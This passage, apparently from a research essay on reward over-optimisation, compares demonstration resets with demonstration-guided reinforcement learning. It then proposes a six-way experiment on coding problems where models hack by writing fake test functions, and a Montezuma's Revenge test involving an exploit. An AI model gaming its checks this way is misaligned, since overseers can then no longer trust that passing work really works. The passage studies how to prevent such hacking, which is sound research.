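The comparison between PPO and the method with resets is perhaps the closest to a direct test. GPT-4 preferred the texts from the method with resets, and it wasn't the reward model used in training, so the improvement was probably more than a higher score from a flawed reward model. But GPT-4 may share some of the reward model's mistakes, and this preference doesn't show whether the resets reduced over-optimisation or simply taught the model to write better summaries.

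Human demonstrations can limit over-optimisation more directly by setting a target for the reward. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) train a language model to match the reward model's score for a human-written text rather than maximise its score. If the human text scores 6, an answer that scores 9 is as far from the target as one that scores 3, so the model gains nothing by finding text that the reward model overrates.

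This removes much of the incentive to hack, but also the incentive to do better than the person. Salimans and Chen's agent would have had no reason to collect the extra diamonds. A demonstration reset, by contrast, leaves the learner free to beat the demonstrator, whether legitimately or by reward hacking. The two methods use different parts of a demonstration, so a designer could combine them where matching human performance is good enough.

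### An experiment to settle the question

The coding problems of Deng and colleagues would suit a direct test, because a program can check whether the model wrote its own test function and whether its solution really works. An honest prefix would make honest success easier, but the model could still add a fake test function after finishing the solution properly.

The experiment could train the same model in six ways:

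| Training | Where attempts begin | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The bare problem | How much hacking occurs without help |
| Easier problems | The bare problem, with problems easy enough to match the success rate with prefixes | Whether honest successes alone explain the effect |
| Fading human prefixes | Inside a person's solution, moving back to the bare problem | Whether protection lasts after the prefixes end |
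| Permanent human prefixes | Half inside a person's solution and half at the bare problem | Whether a steady mixture works better than fading |
| Unfiltered model prefixes | Inside any solution from the model that earned the reward | Whether hacks in the start states spread |
| Filtered model prefixes | Inside the model's honest solutions only | Whether removing those hacks is enough |

The experiment would test every model on problems without a prefix. It would mainly measure the share of attempts that hack, the training step at which hacking takes over, and the share of problems solved honestly. Comparing the models at equal honest ability, as well as after equal training, would avoid favoring a method just because its model is too weak to hack. Training would have to continue for several hundred steps after the last prefix is removed, since hacking might only catch up then.

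The experiment would need many runs, because the timing of hacking varies a great deal. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the typical timing in five more runs of the same training, the prediction was off by about 24 per cent on average. Twenty runs of each of the six kinds would make 120 in total. Their runs averaged 49 GPU-hours for a four-billion-parameter model, so 120 would take about 5,900 GPU-hours, roughly two thirds of what they used for their own dataset. Repeating the experiment with a hack that earns more reward than an honest solution would test whether a head start still helps in that case.

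A smaller test in Montezuma's Revenge could show what happens when the demonstration contains a hack. One group of policies would start from routes that use the treasure room curse, and another from routes that don't. Both groups would have the same reward and enough time after each recording ends to discover the exploit. *Go-Explore* found both kinds of route but trained policies only on routes that didn't use the curse.
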